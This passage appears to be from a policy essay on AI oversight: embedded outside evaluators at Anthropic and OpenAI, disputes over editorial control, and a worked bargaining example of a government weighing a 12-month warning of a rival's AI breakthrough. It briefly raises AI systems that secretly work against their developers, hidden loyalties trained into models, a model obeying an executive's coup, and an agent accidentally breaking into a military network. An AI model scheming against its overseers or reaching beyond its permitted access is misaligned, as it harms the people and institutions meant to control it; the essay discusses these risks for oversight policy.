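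Such outsiders are called embedded evaluators. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give them access similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Later that month, leading American AI companies signed a voluntary agreement at the White House whose terms included outside auditors or evaluators.

Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI so far. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, the company says that it has begun giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR will publish its results. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups, including METR, on November 16. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of groups but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise of employee-level access.

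The evaluators' freedom to publish is still in dispute. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control in early October, according to two people familiar with the talks. Anthropic says it now lets evaluators it has previously worked with decide what to publish, but reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI says it removes only confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major cuts. Editorial control can protect a company's legitimate secrets, but a plotter inside the company could also use it to remove evidence.

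Evaluators also rely on employees who are willing to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for mishandling sensitive information. Two of them believe they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to CNBC's *AI’s quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Evaluators' financial ties to the companies they evaluate are another weakness. Anthropic pays its first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, and the two companies already had a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out.

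The larger objection is that the evaluators are mostly looking for AI systems that secretly work against their developers, the subject of Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). That danger has little to do with developers who secretly work against everyone else. The two overlap when someone has trained a hidden loyalty into a model, because a search for hidden goals might find it. But if an executive openly ordered an obedient model to help with a coup, there would be no hidden goal to find. To catch that, evaluators would need records of how people inside the company use its models, and someone outside the company to report to.

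Voluntary promises by companies also don't protect against government plotters working inside a classified project. Legislators would have to require outside access to government projects too, and give evaluators a protected way to report to courts or the legislature.

### A warning of 12 months

Suppose a government learns that a rival may be 12 months from an AI breakthrough that would overcome the government's defences. Its analysts think there is a 40% chance that the breakthrough is that close. With the payoffs from the bargaining example, attacking is worth 6 and waiting is worth 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 3.7 = 5.7, so an attack looks slightly better if the government would only wait during that year.

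**It shares the warning.** The government tells the rival what it suspects and asks for an inspection. Suppose that a rival far from a breakthrough would agree 80% of the time, and one close to it would agree only 20% of the time, hoping to mislead the inspectors. In 100 cases like this one, the results would be:

| | Breakthrough is near | Breakthrough is not near | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival agrees | 8 | 48 | 56 |
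| Rival refuses | 32 | 12 | 44 |

If the rival agrees to inspections, the chance that a breakthrough is near falls from 40% to 14%, even if the inspectors find nothing useful, and waiting becomes the better choice. If the rival refuses, the chance rises to 73%. A government that attacked only after a refusal would attack in 44 cases instead of all 100, and would be mistaken in 12 instead of 60. In the eight cases at the top left, the government would still be surprised, because the rival agrees to inspections even though a breakthrough is near, which falsely reassures the government.

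Sharing has other drawbacks. The rival may work out who leaked the information, hide the project better or speed it up. It may also refuse for reasons unrelated to the breakthrough. In September Trump said the United States was at least a year ahead of China and that he was "not looking to open it up", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. If leaders who are ahead always refuse, a refusal provides no new information, and the chance stays at 40%.

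**The government hides the warning.** It protects its source and spends the year preparing. If the chance of a breakthrough is 40%, even a partial countermeasure would make waiting the better choice, provided it kept the government's chance of winning a war at 29% instead of letting it fall to 20%.

If a government keeps a warning secret while it prepares, its rival may see some of the preparations without knowing the reason for them. Repairing computer networks looks harmless, but sending missile submarines to sea or moving launchers out of their bases could look like preparation for an attack. Secrecy also keeps the government from asking the rival about the warning and learning from its answer. If the few officials who know about the warning are convinced that it is true, nobody else can correct them.

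**The government has no private, trusted channel to the rival.** If it wants to ask about the project, it could go through a third country or speak in public. A public warning can calm people, as the State Department's announcement before China's first nuclear test did, but Washington had already decided to tolerate that bomb. Announcing that a rival is a year from dominating the world would put the government under pressure to act and encourage everyone else to race.

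This differs from choosing to hide the warning, because a government with a channel can change its mind. Suppose that in the eighth month one of the rival's AI agents accidentally breaks into a military network. The rival can use the channel to explain at once and offer evidence, and the government can use it to mention its larger fear. If there is no channel, the break-in looks like the start of the attack the government has been expecting.

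A government could hardly set up such a channel after the warning came. The United States and China took six months just to agree to have one, from the Beijing summit in May 2026 to the Shenzhen meeting in November. That is half of the 12 months of warning, and they had no crisis to distract them.
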